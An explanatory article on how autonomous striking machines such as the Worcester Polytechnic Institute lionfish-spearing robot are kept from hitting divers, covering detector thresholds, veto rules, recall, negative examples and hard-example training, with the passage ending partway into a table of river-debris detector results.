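# Keeping autonomous machines from striking people: excluding protected targets with training images, and the limits of the method

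## What it means to exclude a person from a machine's targets

Some autonomous machines find an object with a camera and then spear, inject, poison or shoot it, without a person approving each strike. A machine's target class is the kind of object its developers built it to hit. A protected class is a kind of object it must never hit, most obviously people. One way to keep the two apart is to add images of protected objects to the pictures used to train the machine's recognition software. The developers hope that what the software learns from them will also apply to the people the machine encounters later.

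Students at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts used training images of divers to exclude people from a robot's targets. *Autonomous Lionfish Harvester* (Lombardi, Godsey and colleagues, 2018) describes their machine, a spear mechanism for an underwater robot that hunts lionfish, a venomous fish that has invaded Caribbean reefs. A simplified robot of this kind is enough to show where an exclusion can fail.

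### From the camera image to the strike

Suppose the robot is hovering in front of a reef with its spear cocked. Its camera sends the software an image as a grid of colour values. A detector, a program trained to mark objects in images, then processes the grid. Its developers built it from examples rather than hand-written rules. They supplied many images in which people had marked the objects, and a training procedure adjusted the detector's internal numbers until its output came close to those marks.

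For every object it marks, the detector returns a box around the object in the image, a class label such as "lionfish" or "diver", and a confidence score. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) lists the same three elements for a system that uses a camera to help aircraft land. The score is a number between 0 and 1, but it need not be a probability. Of all the boxes with a lionfish score of 0.8, well under 80 percent may contain a lionfish.

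Detectors return plenty of weak detections, so the developers set a threshold, the score above which a detection counts. If R is a box, p(R) its score and c the threshold, the detections that survive are

D(c) = { R : p(R) > c }.

All later steps use only D(c). With a threshold of 0.5, a diver whose box scores 0.49 is left out of D(c), so the later steps have no more record of that diver than if the diver had not been in the picture.

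The next step is the firing rule, which is ordinary programming. In the WPI design, the lionfish must be in the right place in the image and about 50 centimetres away. The robot measures the distance by comparing images from its two cameras. If these conditions are met and a last check finds no diver among the detections, the mechanism releases the spear. The students measured an average spear speed of about 3 metres per second in their pool, so the spear crosses half a metre in roughly a sixth of a second, and the robot cannot recall it if a later image shows a diver.

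The last check is a veto, a rule that blocks the strike whenever the detector reports a protected object. The rule has access only to the list of detections, so a diver the detector fails to report won't trigger the veto.

### The false target and the missed person

A diver in red-and-white striped fins swims past the robot. There is no fish in the picture, but the detector puts a box around one fin and labels it "lionfish" with a score of 0.83. The score is above the threshold of 0.7 and the distance is right, so the robot fires. This error, in which the detector labels a protected or harmless object as the target, is called a false target. To correct it, the developers collect pictures of divers in striped fins, mark them as containing no lionfish, and retrain the detector. If the training works, the same fin now scores 0.15 and the robot does not fire.

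In another scene, a real lionfish is in front of the robot, and the detector labels it correctly with a score of 0.95. Behind the fish, a diver in black neoprene is bending over a coral head, so that only a shoulder and one arm show. The detector returns no box for the diver, so the veto does not act, and the robot fires at the fish with the diver in the line of the spear. This error is a missed person. Retraining on striped fins does not help, because it lowers the lionfish score of divers, and the shoulder's lionfish score was already low. The veto needed a detection labelled "diver" to stop the shot.

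A detector can also make both errors at once, by labeling the fin a lionfish and drawing no box around the diver. A veto would have stopped that shot if the detector had drawn a separate box around the diver's head or torso. Better detection of people therefore also gives some protection against false targets. There is little reason to expect that reducing false targets would improve the detection of people.

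Recall on people, the share of people the detector finds, is the measure that matters for the veto. It equals one minus the rate of missed people. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026), which tests software that identifies images where a detector has missed someone, uses recall on people as its primary safety measure.

Detectors are known to miss people more often when they are partly hidden, like the diver behind the coral. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) lists published results for ten pedestrian detectors from 2018 to 2022. Each result is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over nine settings that range from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. The ten detectors missed between 8.7 and 11.0 percent of pedestrians who were at least 65 percent visible, and the nine with a published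 figure for less visible pedestrians missed between 32.6 and 53.3 percent of them. These results are for street scenes, not underwater ones, and newer detectors presumably do better.

Developers can set the threshold for detecting divers well below the one for fish, and they have good reason to. A high threshold for "lionfish" prevents false targets, while a low threshold for "diver" allows even weak evidence of a person to block a strike. Lombardi and colleagues wanted a lock that would disable the harvester at "even the slightest possibility of a human being present". Lowering the diver threshold reduces precision, the share of the detections of a class that are right, so the system mistakes more rocks and shadows for divers and more lionfish escape.

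A low threshold also protects only people for whom the detector has returned a usable score. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) counts an object as missed outright when the detector returns no box for it, or a box with a score below 0.1, and concludes that adjusting the threshold afterwards cannot recover such objects. The shoulder behind the fish may well be missed in this way.

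*RAMS* (2026) shows how badly this can limit a veto. It describes a system for small onboard computers that switches between detectors of different sizes. Whenever the detector in use reports a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, a safety override switches the system to a more capable detector. On a standard set of driving images, the smallest detector found 24.2 percent of these road users. *RAMS* therefore estimates that the override does nothing in about 76 percent of the images that contain one. (This estimate is rough because it applies a miss rate per person to images, and the paper's own miss rate per image is 55.3 percent.) The largest detector found 59.0 percent, but only about a third of its detections were right. Better hardware and a better detector would improve all these numbers, but the override would still depend on the detector. *RAMS* describes this dependence as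 a constraint on any reactive rule that relies on an imperfect detector, and a lionfish robot's veto is such a rule.

### Three ways of telling a machine what not to hit

The simplest way is to train the detector on lionfish and leave divers out. The developers then rely on divers not looking like lionfish. That is often a reasonable assumption, but nothing in the training has lowered the lionfish score a diver receives. The detector also has no label for divers, so it cannot report one to block the spear from firing. Zandi, Azami and colleagues (2026) point out the same limit in *ROD-Dataset*, their paper on a collection of street images for software that warns blind or distracted pedestrians. A detector trained without manhole covers will not warn pedestrians about a manhole.

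The developers can instead label divers as "not a target". A training image, or part of one, labelled as not containing the target is called a negative example, and the retraining on striped fins above used these. Negative examples are meant to stop the software from mistaking a diver for a lionfish, but they lead it to treat a diver like a rock or a grouper, with either no detection or a general "not a lionfish". Neither output shows that a person is there, so the firing rule cannot use it to hold fire on a real lionfish beside them. The problem is worse if the software gives a single label to the whole picture, because it must then label a picture containing both a lionfish and a diver as either "lionfish" or "not a lionfish".

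Developers can instead make "diver" its own class and program the robot to hold fire when it detects a diver next to a valid target. This takes more work because someone has to collect pictures of divers and draw a box around each one. In a detector that learns several classes together, a box marked "diver" ordinarily also counts as a negative example for "lionfish", so this approach tends to include the benefit of the previous one. Of the three approaches, only this one addresses the missed person, and its protection is limited by the detector's recall on people.

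These approaches are easy to confuse. WPI's announcement of the robot (2018) quoted one of the project's advisers as saying that the students had shown it "pictures of what it absolutely must not aim at". That could describe either negative examples or a blocking class, which protect a diver in different situations. The students' own report shows that their design used both, with one group for things that are not lionfish and another for things whose presence should prevent firing. For many other machines, outsiders have only a description like the adviser's.

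### Why overall accuracy says little about safety

Developers and press offices like to sum up a recognition system's performance in one figure, often accuracy, which is the share of all answers that are right. Suppose a tester runs the diver detector on 1,000 images from the reef, 10 of which show a diver. The detector misses the diver in 5 of those 10 and makes no other mistakes.

| | Detector reports a diver | Detector reports no diver | Total |
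|---|---|---|---|
| Diver in the image | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| No diver in the image | 0 | 990 | 990 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is (5 + 990) / 1,000, or 99.5 percent. Precision is 5 out of 5, or 100 percent. Recall is 5 out of 10, so the veto fails for half of the divers.

A program that always answers "no diver" would reach 99.0 percent on the same images. Google uses this extreme case in its teaching material on machine learning, where a model that never reports a rare class scores 99 percent "despite being useless". A veto that works half the time is therefore only half a percentage point more accurate than no veto at all. Accuracy rises as divers become rarer. With one diver image in 10,000 and the same recall of 50 percent, it reaches 99.995 percent. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* calls such a set of images imbalanced, and a robot that works on reefs where it seldom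 meets anyone will routinely produce imbalanced sets.

Ten diver images are also too few to measure recall reliably. If a detector finds 5 people out of 10, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 19 to 81 percent. A tester needs many more pictures of divers to find out whether the veto works, however rarely divers appear in real use.

More refined summary figures do not remove the problem. Developers commonly set the threshold so as to get the best F1 score, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* notes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

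F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and it comes to about 0.67 for the detector in the table. The formula treats precision and recall alike, so a harpooned diver weighs as much in it as a lionfish that escaped because of a false alarm. That may be a sensible balance for sorting holiday photographs. Zandi and colleagues found a related mismatch when they compared six small detectors on their street images. The detector with the best mean average precision, the customary overall mark in this field, was not the one with the highest recall, so a developer who chose by the overall mark would not have chosen the detector that missed the fewest obstacles. They therefore give recall separately for each of their 25 classes. For a machine that strikes, the least a buyer could ask for is the recall on people, with the number of people in the test and the threshold that the tester used.

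### When conditions change

A detector's recall, however well measured, may not hold for images unlike those it was tested on. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training images and the conditions of use. Under water, a change in depth is enough to cause one. Red light has faded greatly by 5 metres and orange by 10, as Lombardi and colleagues note, so a red wetsuit photographed near the surface has a different colour further down. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike anything in the training data. A diver riding an underwater scooter would be one for a detector trained only on pictures of people swimming.

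When conditions differ from those in training, it matters which type of error increases. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews research on this problem in road vehicles, including an experiment in which Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one collection of street images and tested it on another. At the threshold they had selected, its errors were mostly missed objects. In a second study, on street scenes with artificial fog, a correction made the confidence scores more trustworthy, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. Both groups had tuned their thresholds once, on images like those in training, and the review concludes that neither method guarantees any particular miss rate after conditions change.

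If the robot misses a lionfish, it fails to catch it, but if it misses a diver, the veto that should stop it from firing does not work. Street images cannot show whether detectors behave the same way under water as these did on the road. If they do, a robot in murky water will catch fewer lionfish and, when it does fire, protect divers less well than its test results suggested.

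## The lionfish robot that was shown pictures of divers

The WPI students worked to a list of eleven requirements that their advisers had approved. The harvester had to work at a depth of 5 metres, because the university pool is that deep, and take at least four fish in one dive. Its vision software had to recognise lionfish from several angles with an accuracy above 80 percent. It also needed a "mechanical safety lock and computer vision lock". According to Lombardi and colleagues, the mechanical lock should prevent unintended firing, and the vision lock should disable the system at the slightest possibility that a person is there.

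The robot had a numerical target for recognising lionfish, 80 percent, but none for recognising divers. A tester could have failed it for recognising only 75 percent of lionfish, but had no stated figure for failing it on divers. The vision lock's wording doesn't specify how many divers the software may miss, at what distance, or how much of a diver has to be visible, although it sounds much stricter than an 80 percent target.

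The students took the danger seriously. They call their machine an "automated hunter-killer robot", and when they discuss the ethics of building it, they answer the objection that it could shoot people with a vision system that "will not shoot a human". However, their first plan for the program had no step to check for people. In that plan the robot dives, searches, confirms that it has found a lionfish, aims, fires and reloads, and it surfaces if it leaks or runs low on power. They added the check for people later, with the vision software, and changed it several times before the project ended.

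### What each redesign did for a diver

The students began with Inception, an image classifier that others had trained on a large collection of photographs. They retrained only its last layer, which takes far fewer pictures than training from scratch, to sort pictures into three groups: lionfish, things that are not lionfish, and things, including people, whose presence should stop the harvester from firing. A classifier labels a whole picture without marking where anything is. A separate program called TensorBox was to draw boxes around lionfish and divers.

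Including a group that forbids firing does not guarantee that the robot will hold fire, because another group can outscore it. The classifier's scores usually add up to 1, so a high score for one group limits the others. If a picture shows a lionfish beside a diver and the lionfish group scores 0.70, the forbidding group can score 0.30 at most. A program that follows the highest score will then fire, while one that holds fire whenever the forbidding group scores above 0.05 probably will not. Lombardi and colleagues wanted the harvester not to shoot if it sees a human, but they give no rule for turning the three scores into a decision.

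They then reduced the three groups to two, lionfish and non-lionfish, and let the program continue if the lionfish score was above a set percentage. The classifier was still much too slow. Antaya, Conroy and colleagues (2019), the next WPI team to work on lionfish, reported in *Lionfish Bot 2.0 2018-2019 Final Report* that it took 4 to 5 seconds per picture on the robot's small onboard computer. The change was a step back for protecting divers, because they were now only negative examples at this stage, with no label that could forbid a shot.

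A plug-in chip for running neural networks solved the speed problem, cutting the time to about a tenth of a second. The students then switched to the standard Inception model without retraining it, although the added speed would also have let them return to three groups. They chose Inception because it was now fast enough and its hundreds of extra labels might be useful to later teams. With the total divided among so many labels, the score for lionfish fell sharply, and a fixed percentage no longer worked. The new rule let the program proceed if "lionfish" was among the five most likely labels.

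This rule is very permissive. Because the scores add up to 1, the fifth-highest cannot exceed 0.2, and it is often tiny. If the network gives "coral reef" a score of 0.96, the next four labels share 0.04, so the fifth scores 0.01 at most. Even if that fifth label were "lionfish", the program would still continue. A diver in striped fins could easily pass this test. The students describe no use of any label except "lionfish" in this step, so the classifier had become a coarse filter that did not deliberately protect divers. Any protection for them had to come from the next step.

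The students also changed the detector that performed that step, replacing TensorBox with a detection library from Google and then with MobileNet-SSD, a small detector that the plug-in chip could run. They trained it to detect the front of a lionfish, the side of a lionfish, the best point on a lionfish to aim at, and divers. For each of these, they collected hundreds of pictures and drew boxes around the objects by hand. The robot steers towards the aiming point if the detector finds one. Otherwise it steers towards the fish's side, and if it can see only the front, it tries to swim around the fish. If the detector finds a diver, the robot does not fire.

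This last version is clearly the best of the four for divers. A detector can draw one box around the fish and another around the person beside it, so the two labels do not have to share a single total for the whole picture. The students also collected about as many pictures of divers as of each view of the fish. They say they moved to MobileNet-SSD because the chip's software supported it. The protection of divers got worse and then better as a side effect of the search for speed, and the students report no comparison of the versions on pictures of divers.

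### The written lock and the rule the students built

The robot makes its last check for divers after measuring the distance. This order makes sense because the measurement is the slow step, and a check made before it would be out of date. The check can stop a strike, but it falls short of the lock in the requirements.

The requirement was to disable the system, but the program the students describe only withholds the shot and goes back to searching for lionfish, with the spear still cocked. If the diver stays near the fish, the robot will find the fish again and repeat the check, and each repetition gives the detector another chance to miss the diver. A lock would have kept the spear from firing until somebody on the boat released it. That would have been a nuisance on a busy reef, which is probably why a team that wanted the robot to hunt independently did not build one.

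"Slightest possibility" also implies a very low threshold for divers. Lombardi and colleagues state no threshold for the diver class, so readers cannot tell whether detecting a diver at 0.2 confidence would have stopped the spear. They also do not describe a separate mechanical lock in their results. The trigger holds the rod back until a command arrives, but a safety lock is meant to guard against the trigger itself.

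The vision program, whose code is not in the students' report, runs on one small computer. A second, simpler controller works the trigger and the motors, and its code is in the report's appendix. About every hundredth of a second, this controller checks a single input from the vision program and starts the firing sequence if it finds a signal. It has no other input that could indicate a diver. The requirements also called for a signal from the submarine to control whether the harvester may fire, but the controller does not read one. Protecting a diver therefore depends entirely on the vision program not sending the firing signal.

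Once the sequence has begun, the controller does not look at the input again until the shot and the reloading are over. This matters because the sequence is slow. The controller switches on the trigger and then turns the reloading motor by one gear tooth, which frees the rod. With the values printed in the code, that turn takes 6,666 pulses of 0.8 milliseconds each,

6,666 × 0.0008 s ≈ 5.3 s.

The rod may come free before the last pulse, so 5.3 seconds is an upper limit, and the students may have fired with other settings. Still, the picture in which the detector found no diver could be several seconds old when the spear starts to move. A diver drifting at 0.2 metres per second covers about a metre in 5.3 seconds. The spear takes only a sixth of a second to reach the fish. The students could easily have fixed this by having the vision program keep checking for divers and the controller reread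 its input at every pulse, stopping if the signal had gone.

### What the camera can see from half a metre

The robot fires from about 50 centimetres because a lionfish will usually let it come that close. The short distance limits the danger to people. The rod stays attached to the machine and travels roughly half a metre, so it cannot reach a diver well behind the fish. In early tests the tip sometimes slid off the rod in mid-shot, which the students stopped by cutting vents to let water out of the tip. Someone very close to the fish, such as a diver reaching for it with a net, is still at risk.

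A camera sees little of a person who is that close. At a distance d, a camera with an angle of view θ covers a strip of width

w = 2 d tan(θ/2).

Lombardi and colleagues do not give their cameras' angle of view. If it was 60 degrees, the view would be 2.3 metres wide at a distance of 2 metres, enough for a whole diver, but only 58 centimetres wide at half a metre. At that distance the image would show a hand and forearm, or part of a mask. If the students' pictures were like most photographs of divers, they showed much more of the body, and the detector was trained on few images of a lone forearm.

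The camera is also off to one side of the spear, so the robot has to bring the fish to a point left or right of the middle of the picture before it fires. If the camera sits 15 centimetres to the right of the spear, again an assumed figure, then 44 of the 58 centimetres it covers at the distance of the fish lie to the right of the aiming point and 14 to the left. A hand coming from the right enters the picture early, but one coming from the left can be 15 centimetres from the spear's path, less than the length of the fish, and still be out of view.

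The harvester had a second camera, but it used that camera's pictures only to measure distance, and the detector never searched them for divers. The students considered having the two cameras take turns on the plug-in chip and working out the distance by comparing the two sets of boxes. They calculated that each camera could then take at most half a second per picture, and the recognition step at that time needed only a quarter of a second. In the end they measured distance another way. Taking turns would also have let the detector search for divers from both sides of the spear and would have required almost nothing extra, but the students discuss the idea only as a way of measuring distance.

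To avoid striking a hand outside the picture, the robot needs a wider view or a sensor that covers the sides, or the program has to block firing for a minute or so after it detects a diver. A better detector or more photographs of divers would not help.

### What the students measured, and what the university announced

The students tested the parts of the harvester in the laboratory and then under water. In a water tank, they fired the spear at a dead fish about the size of a lionfish and pierced it. They had also planned to test the complete system under water but did not get that far. Their budget of 1,250 dollars did not cover the submarine, so they designed the final demonstration around a diver who would carry the harvester and follow arrows on a small display. The diver would have been the first person near the working machine, and would have been behind both cameras.

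The report does not give the vision software's recall on divers, meaning the share of diver pictures it correctly identified. It mentions no diver pictures kept back for testing, and the only outputs it shows from the software are an example of the classifier's labels and a picture with boxes on a lionfish. It also gives no measured accuracy for lionfish, although the requirements had set a figure. The students conclude that their prototype passed its tests on land and met almost all the requirements, with salt water as the exception. For the vision lock, that conclusion rests on the fact that the lock exists, since they report no test of how often it worked.

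Four months later WPI was more definite. It said the students had shown the system thousands of pictures of lionfish, in different colours and light and from different angles, and had trained it to recognise the fish with more than 95 percent accuracy. The number of pictures is consistent with the students' account, because hundreds for each of three views of a lionfish could well come to more than a thousand. The 95 percent figure does not appear in their report. It may come from a test they left out, or from one of the retrained classifiers they later dropped, in which case it did not describe the final machine.

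The 95 percent figure is for lionfish, but the announcement puts it directly before a remark about pictures of divers by Craig Putnam, one of the advisers, so a quick reader could think it covers both. Ralph, in *Lionfish Bot 2.0 International Studies Report*, writes that more than 80 news outlets covered the robot. The next student team, Antaya and colleagues, was also generous in calling the harvester "fully functional", since nobody had yet run the complete machine under water.

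### The robot with a driver

The second WPI team joined Robots in Service of the Environment (RSE), a non-profit that iRobot co-founder Colin Angle had set up in 2015, instead of continuing with the spear. RSE's robot carries two metal plates in front of a long tube. It stuns a lionfish with a current between the plates and then draws the fish into the tube alive. In RSE's field tests, the shock worked only if the fish was within about 3 inches of one of the plates, so its range is much shorter than the spear's. Antaya and colleagues measured the electric field around copies of the plates in a tank to find a better plate shape, but did not examine what the current would do to a diver's hand.

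Antaya and colleagues describe an operator who steers the robot until a lionfish is between the plates and then delivers the shock. Ralph, a member of the same team, writes that RSE intended to make its second version fully autonomous. The robot evidently still had a driver two years later, when Gangaramaney, Ferriera and colleagues (2021) described it in *Lionfish* as controlled with a game controller over a 200-metre tether. A driver also relies on a camera and can miss a hand at the edge of the picture. But a driver who has just seen a diver swim out of view knows that the diver is still nearby, while the students' 2018 program kept no such memory.

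The WPI students seem to have given up the spear because of legal restrictions rather than to protect divers. A contact in the Cayman Islands had told them that a robot working on a reef must not touch the coral, must not be designed to catch other species, and should not use a spear-like mechanism. Some Caribbean countries have strict laws on spears, and Ralph says that this pushed the design towards the electric plates. The conditions he lists concern fish and coral, not people in the water, although he does not claim that the list is complete.

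During the first year of the project, a group of WPI students protested against it, arguing that technology should never be used to do harm, and one online commenter feared that a malfunctioning robot would threaten divers. Ralph thinks much of the alarm came from misinformation. But he accepts that an autonomous machine can make a mistake and hurt someone, and he says engineers who find that concern too serious should consider stopping. He recommends programming safeguards that let the robot target only lionfish. These would address the risk that the robot mistakes something else for a lionfish, but not the risk that it fails to detect a person.

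### Whether the diver class survived

In the second year, Antaya and colleagues collected a larger set of pictures, with 4,280 of lionfish, 1,501 of scuba divers and free divers, 320 of reef sharks and 34 of sea urchins. Divers made up about a quarter of the collection. The urchins were added as negative examples because their spines look like a lionfish's and might cause false detections. The team deliberately used several sources because one batch of pictures came from a single video of a lionfish hunt in Florida and had the same lighting throughout.

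To compare their detectors, the students checked each frame of a 20-second video from RSE's robot, about 200 frames in all. They counted only detections with a score above 0.75. At that threshold, none of the detectors they compared labelled anything else in the clip as a lionfish, and the best one found the lionfish in 71 percent of the frames that contained it. Another detector missed it in every frame but did find lionfish in a different video, shot from another angle, so a change of angle can determine whether a detector finds the fish at all. The 200 frames also show nearly the same scene, so the 71 percent figure could easily be quite different on another reef.

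The students calculated these figures only for lionfish. For divers, they mention only the false alarms. One detector falsely detected a diver in about ten frames of a separate video. Another did so more than 50 times in the 20-second clip, nearly always on the right-hand arm that holds one of the metal plates. The students think it mistook the arm and the plate for part of a person.

These false alarms were harmless with a driver at the controls, because the detector had no power to stop the shock. In an autonomous robot whose detector could veto the shock, they would have blocked the strike in up to a quarter of the frames, with no diver nearby. A developer would then be under pressure to reduce them, and the easy remedies would make the robot less safe. A higher threshold for divers would remove some of the false alarms, but also the low-confidence detections of real people. Ignoring that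 corner of the picture would remove nearly all of them, but the software would then miss a diver's hand near the plate, where the current is. The better remedy is to train the detector on pictures of the empty arm and of the arm with a diver's hand beside it, and then to measure its recall on the hands.

The later teams went back to a WPI robot. In the project's fourth year, Gangaramaney and colleagues worked on navigation and on measuring distance with two cameras. They expected better computer vision to identify lionfish more accurately and "provide additional safety to nearby divers". It would protect divers only from being mistaken for lionfish, unless the robot also became better at detecting divers.

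A year later, Blaufuss, Cochran and colleagues (2022), in *Lionfish*, were building a new spear for what they called a remotely operated vehicle, while also working on autonomous navigation. They tried a detector that others had trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and it detected a person. Such a detector is useful to a small team because it already has a class for people, so the team doesn't have to collect and label pictures of divers. But one successful picture doesn't show how well a detector trained on everyday photographs recognises a diver in a mask and hood, seen from below in green water.

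Their own program marked a lionfish under water with 99 percent confidence. In another picture, it correctly identified lionfish while Putnam was in the frame in diving gear. Of all the scenes in these projects, that one is closest to the case the 2018 vision lock was meant for, and the lock would have required the program to report Putnam as well as the fish.

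## How negative examples change what a detector learns

A label such as "not lionfish" or "diver" affects a detector only through the training procedure. These two labels protect divers in different ways because of the calculations in that procedure.

### One training step by hand

Take a network that sorts small pieces of an image into "lionfish" and "not lionfish". It multiplies and adds the colour values of a piece, layer after layer, using a large set of adjustable numbers that engineers call weights. The last layer produces a raw score for each label, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula known as the softmax converts the raw scores z into confidence scores p that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

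p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

Suppose the piece shows a diver's striped fin, and the raw scores are 1.386 for "lionfish" and 0 for "not lionfish". Since e^1.386 is about 4 and e^0 is 1, the confidence scores are 4/5 = 0.8 and 1/5 = 0.2.

A person has labelled this piece "not lionfish", so the network is badly wrong. The cross-entropy loss expresses how wrong as a single number, the negative natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct label:

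L = −ln p(correct) = −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61.

If the network had given "not lionfish" a confidence of 0.99, the loss would have been only 0.01.

The training procedure then needs to know how the loss would change if each raw score rose a little. This quantity is the gradient, and for the softmax with cross-entropy it has a very simple form,

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − y_i,

where y_i is 1 for the correct label and 0 for any other. For "lionfish" the gradient is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, and for "not lionfish" it is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. A positive gradient means that the score should fall, and a negative one that it should rise.

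If the procedure moves each raw score by half its gradient, "lionfish" falls from 1.386 to 0.986 and "not lionfish" rises from 0 to 0.4. The softmax now gives the fin a lionfish score of 0.64, and the loss falls to 1.03. Three more steps bring the score to 0.49, 0.37 and 0.29. The steps get smaller as the score approaches the label, so a picture whose score is already close to its label hardly changes the network.

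The procedure changes raw scores only by changing the weights, which every picture shares. Suppose half of the change in the fin's raw score comes from weights that respond to stripes and half from weights that respond to a straight rubber edge. A lionfish has stripes but no rubber edge, so the same step also lowers its score, from 0.8 to about 0.73. Training on the next labelled lionfish raises the weights for stripes again and leaves the weights for rubber edges unchanged. After many pictures of both kinds, stripes count towards "lionfish" and rubber edges count against it.

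Adding pictures of divers as negative examples can stop the detector from targeting divers without making it miss lionfish, but only if the training set also contains enough lionfish to offset the drop in lionfish scores that the diver pictures cause. The network will also use any incidental difference that separates the two groups of pictures. If every diver in the training set carries a yellow tank, the detector may learn to lower the score because of the tank, and it may still mistake a diver without one for a lionfish.

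### What the label on a diver changes

Many detectors don't make their classes share a total of 1. They give each class its own yes-or-no score, and train it with a version of the loss known as binary cross-entropy:

L = −Σ_c [ y_c ln p_c + (1 − y_c) ln(1 − p_c) ].

*A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (Grimmer, Wenger and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the typical loss in standard detection software. The gradient on each raw score is still p_c − y_c, but lowering the lionfish score no longer raises any other score, which makes the ways of labelling a diver easy to compare.

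Suppose such a detector gives a diver in striped fins a score of 0.8 for lionfish and 0.1 for each of its other classes.

| How the developers label the diver | Gradient on "lionfish" | Gradient on another class | Lowers false targets? | Can the detector report a diver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No box anywhere in the image | 0.8 | none | Yes | No |
| A box labelled "other" | 0.8 | −0.9 on "other" | Yes | No, only that something else is there |
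| A box labelled "diver" | 0.8 | −0.9 on "diver" | Yes | Yes |

The gradient on "lionfish" is the same in every row, so images without boxes, which take the least labeling work, work as well against false targets as the other options. A catch-all "other" class adds a score that rises equally for divers, groupers, urchins and rocks, so a robot that held fire whenever it detected "other" would almost never fire on a reef. Only the "diver" label trains a score specific enough to divers for the veto to use.

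In Grimmer and colleagues' study of rubbish in a river near Strasbourg, annotators drew boxes around floating rubbish, driftwood, and boats, which the detector had to tell apart from rubbish. The two detectors they examined closely found nearly all the boats in every setting for which they report the figure. A detector can evidently learn a class of things that aren't its target without mistaking them for background. But the boats were kayaks, which are much easier to see than a shoulder behind a coral head, and they all passed the same two cameras on a single day.

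Images without boxes also carry a risk once the detector has a diver class, because an image is a negative example for every class that nobody has marked in it. If a diver appears in the background of an old lionfish photograph without a box, the target "diver" score for that spot is 0. If the detector gives the diver a score of 0.6, the gradient is 0.6 and the training step lowers the score, which teaches the detector to miss people.

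*Multi-Perspective Data Augmentation for Few-Shot Object Detection* (Vu, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect in detectors that learn new classes from a handful of pictures. Objects of the later classes are left unmarked during the initial training, so the detector learns to treat them as background, which makes them harder to learn afterwards. A team could easily cause the same damage by deliberately adding unmarked pictures of divers to prevent false targets. If the same detector supplies the veto, this trains it to ignore the divers it must recognize for the veto to work.

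### Looking for the detector's own mistakes

Most negative examples teach a detector very little. A picture of open water already has a lionfish score near 0, so its gradient is near 0 too. The useful ones are hard negatives, which the current detector wrongly takes for the target. Developers find them with a loop:

1. Train the detector on marked targets and a random selection of negative examples.
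2. Run it on images that contain no targets, so that every detection is a mistake.
3. Add the mistakes to the training set as negative examples.
4. Retrain, and repeat for as long as the new mistakes are worth collecting.

Kah-Kay Sung and Tomaso Poggio used this loop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1990s to train a face detector. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything that is not a face, but the detector's errors show which non-face images are useful for training. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs used the same method to train a pedestrian detector in 2005. They trained a first version with random patches from photographs without people as negative examples, searched all of those photographs for false alarms, and trained again with the false alarms included. Further rounds made little difference to the detector's performance.

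In 2016 Abhinav Shrivastava, Abhinav Gupta and Ross Girshick built the search for hard examples into training. Their method, online hard example mining, computes the loss for every candidate region in the current images and updates the weights using only the regions with the highest losses. Developers no longer have to stop training, collect the detector's mistakes and start again.

For a lionfish robot, the loop would probably find striped fins quickly if somebody in the footage is wearing them, but it cannot find anything the footage doesn't contain.

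The loop also does not help the detector find people, because its images contain no objects of the class in question and so the detector cannot miss any. If developers run it for the diver class, it collects things the detector mistook for divers, such as the robot's own arm in the video that Antaya and colleagues used. Training on those mistakes removes false alarms, but it may also lower the detector's score for a real human arm. To improve recall on people, developers have to run the detector on images that do contain divers, find the divers it missed, and add them to the training set with boxes around them. This takes the same amount of work, and the person checking the images has to know where every diver is.

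Someone should also check the collected mistakes. If the team misses a diver in footage it believes is diver-free, a good detector will find the diver, and the loop will record this correct detection as an error and train the detector to stop making it.

### Why easy background swamps the training

A detector may examine tens of thousands of places in every image, and nearly all of them show water, sand or rock. Suppose 100,000 such places each have a lionfish score of 0.01, close to the correct score of 0. Each adds −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01005 to the loss, for a total of about 1,005. The diver's fin, wrongly scored at 0.8, adds 1.61. The empty places therefore contribute more than 600 times as much loss as the one serious mistake, so training mostly makes slight reductions to scores that are already very low. An easy way to do that is to lower the lionfish score everywhere, including on lionfish.

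Online mining solves this by throwing the easy places away. The focal loss, which Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues at Facebook proposed in 2017, keeps them but shrinks their contribution:

FL = −(1 − p_t)^γ ln p_t.

Here p_t is the detector's confidence in the correct answer, and γ is a number the developers choose, often 2. With γ = 0, the formula is ordinary cross-entropy.

For a patch of water, p_t is 0.99, so the added factor is 0.01² = 0.0001 and the loss drops from 0.01 to 0.000001. The loss from all 100,000 patches now totals about 0.1. For the fin, p_t is 0.2, so the factor is 0.8² = 0.64 and the loss is 0.64 × 1.61 ≈ 1.03, about ten times the total for the empty reef.

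Unlike hard-negative mining, the focal loss can also help with people the detector misses. A marked diver with a diver score of only 0.1 has a loss of 0.9² × 2.30 ≈ 1.87, more than the fin. But an unmarked diver whom the detector correctly finds with a score of 0.9 has the same loss, because the missing box makes the correct answer count as an error. Any method that concentrates on large errors also concentrates on wrong labels, so these methods make careful labelling more important.

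### What happened when researchers added negatives

The river study tests fairly directly how images without boxes affect a detector. Grimmer and colleagues released bottles, bags, polystyrene and wood into the river on one day in March 2025, filmed them with two cameras on the bank, and recovered them downstream. This gave 6,013 images with 12,637 marked objects. For negatives, they used images of the empty river from one cloudy and one sunny day in February, because reflections and eddies can look like floating rubbish. They trained a small detector (YOLOv8-n) and a larger one (YOLOv11-m), with empty images making up 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the total.

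The images were first split at random, so nearly identical frames of the same bottle could land in both the training set and the test set. With that split, the small detector reached a recall of 0.888. Its recall fell to 0.508 when all frames of a scene were kept on the same side of the split. All the results with empty images use this stricter split.

| Detector | Share of empty images | Precision | Recall | Rubbish found | Wood found |
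|---|---|---|---|---|---|
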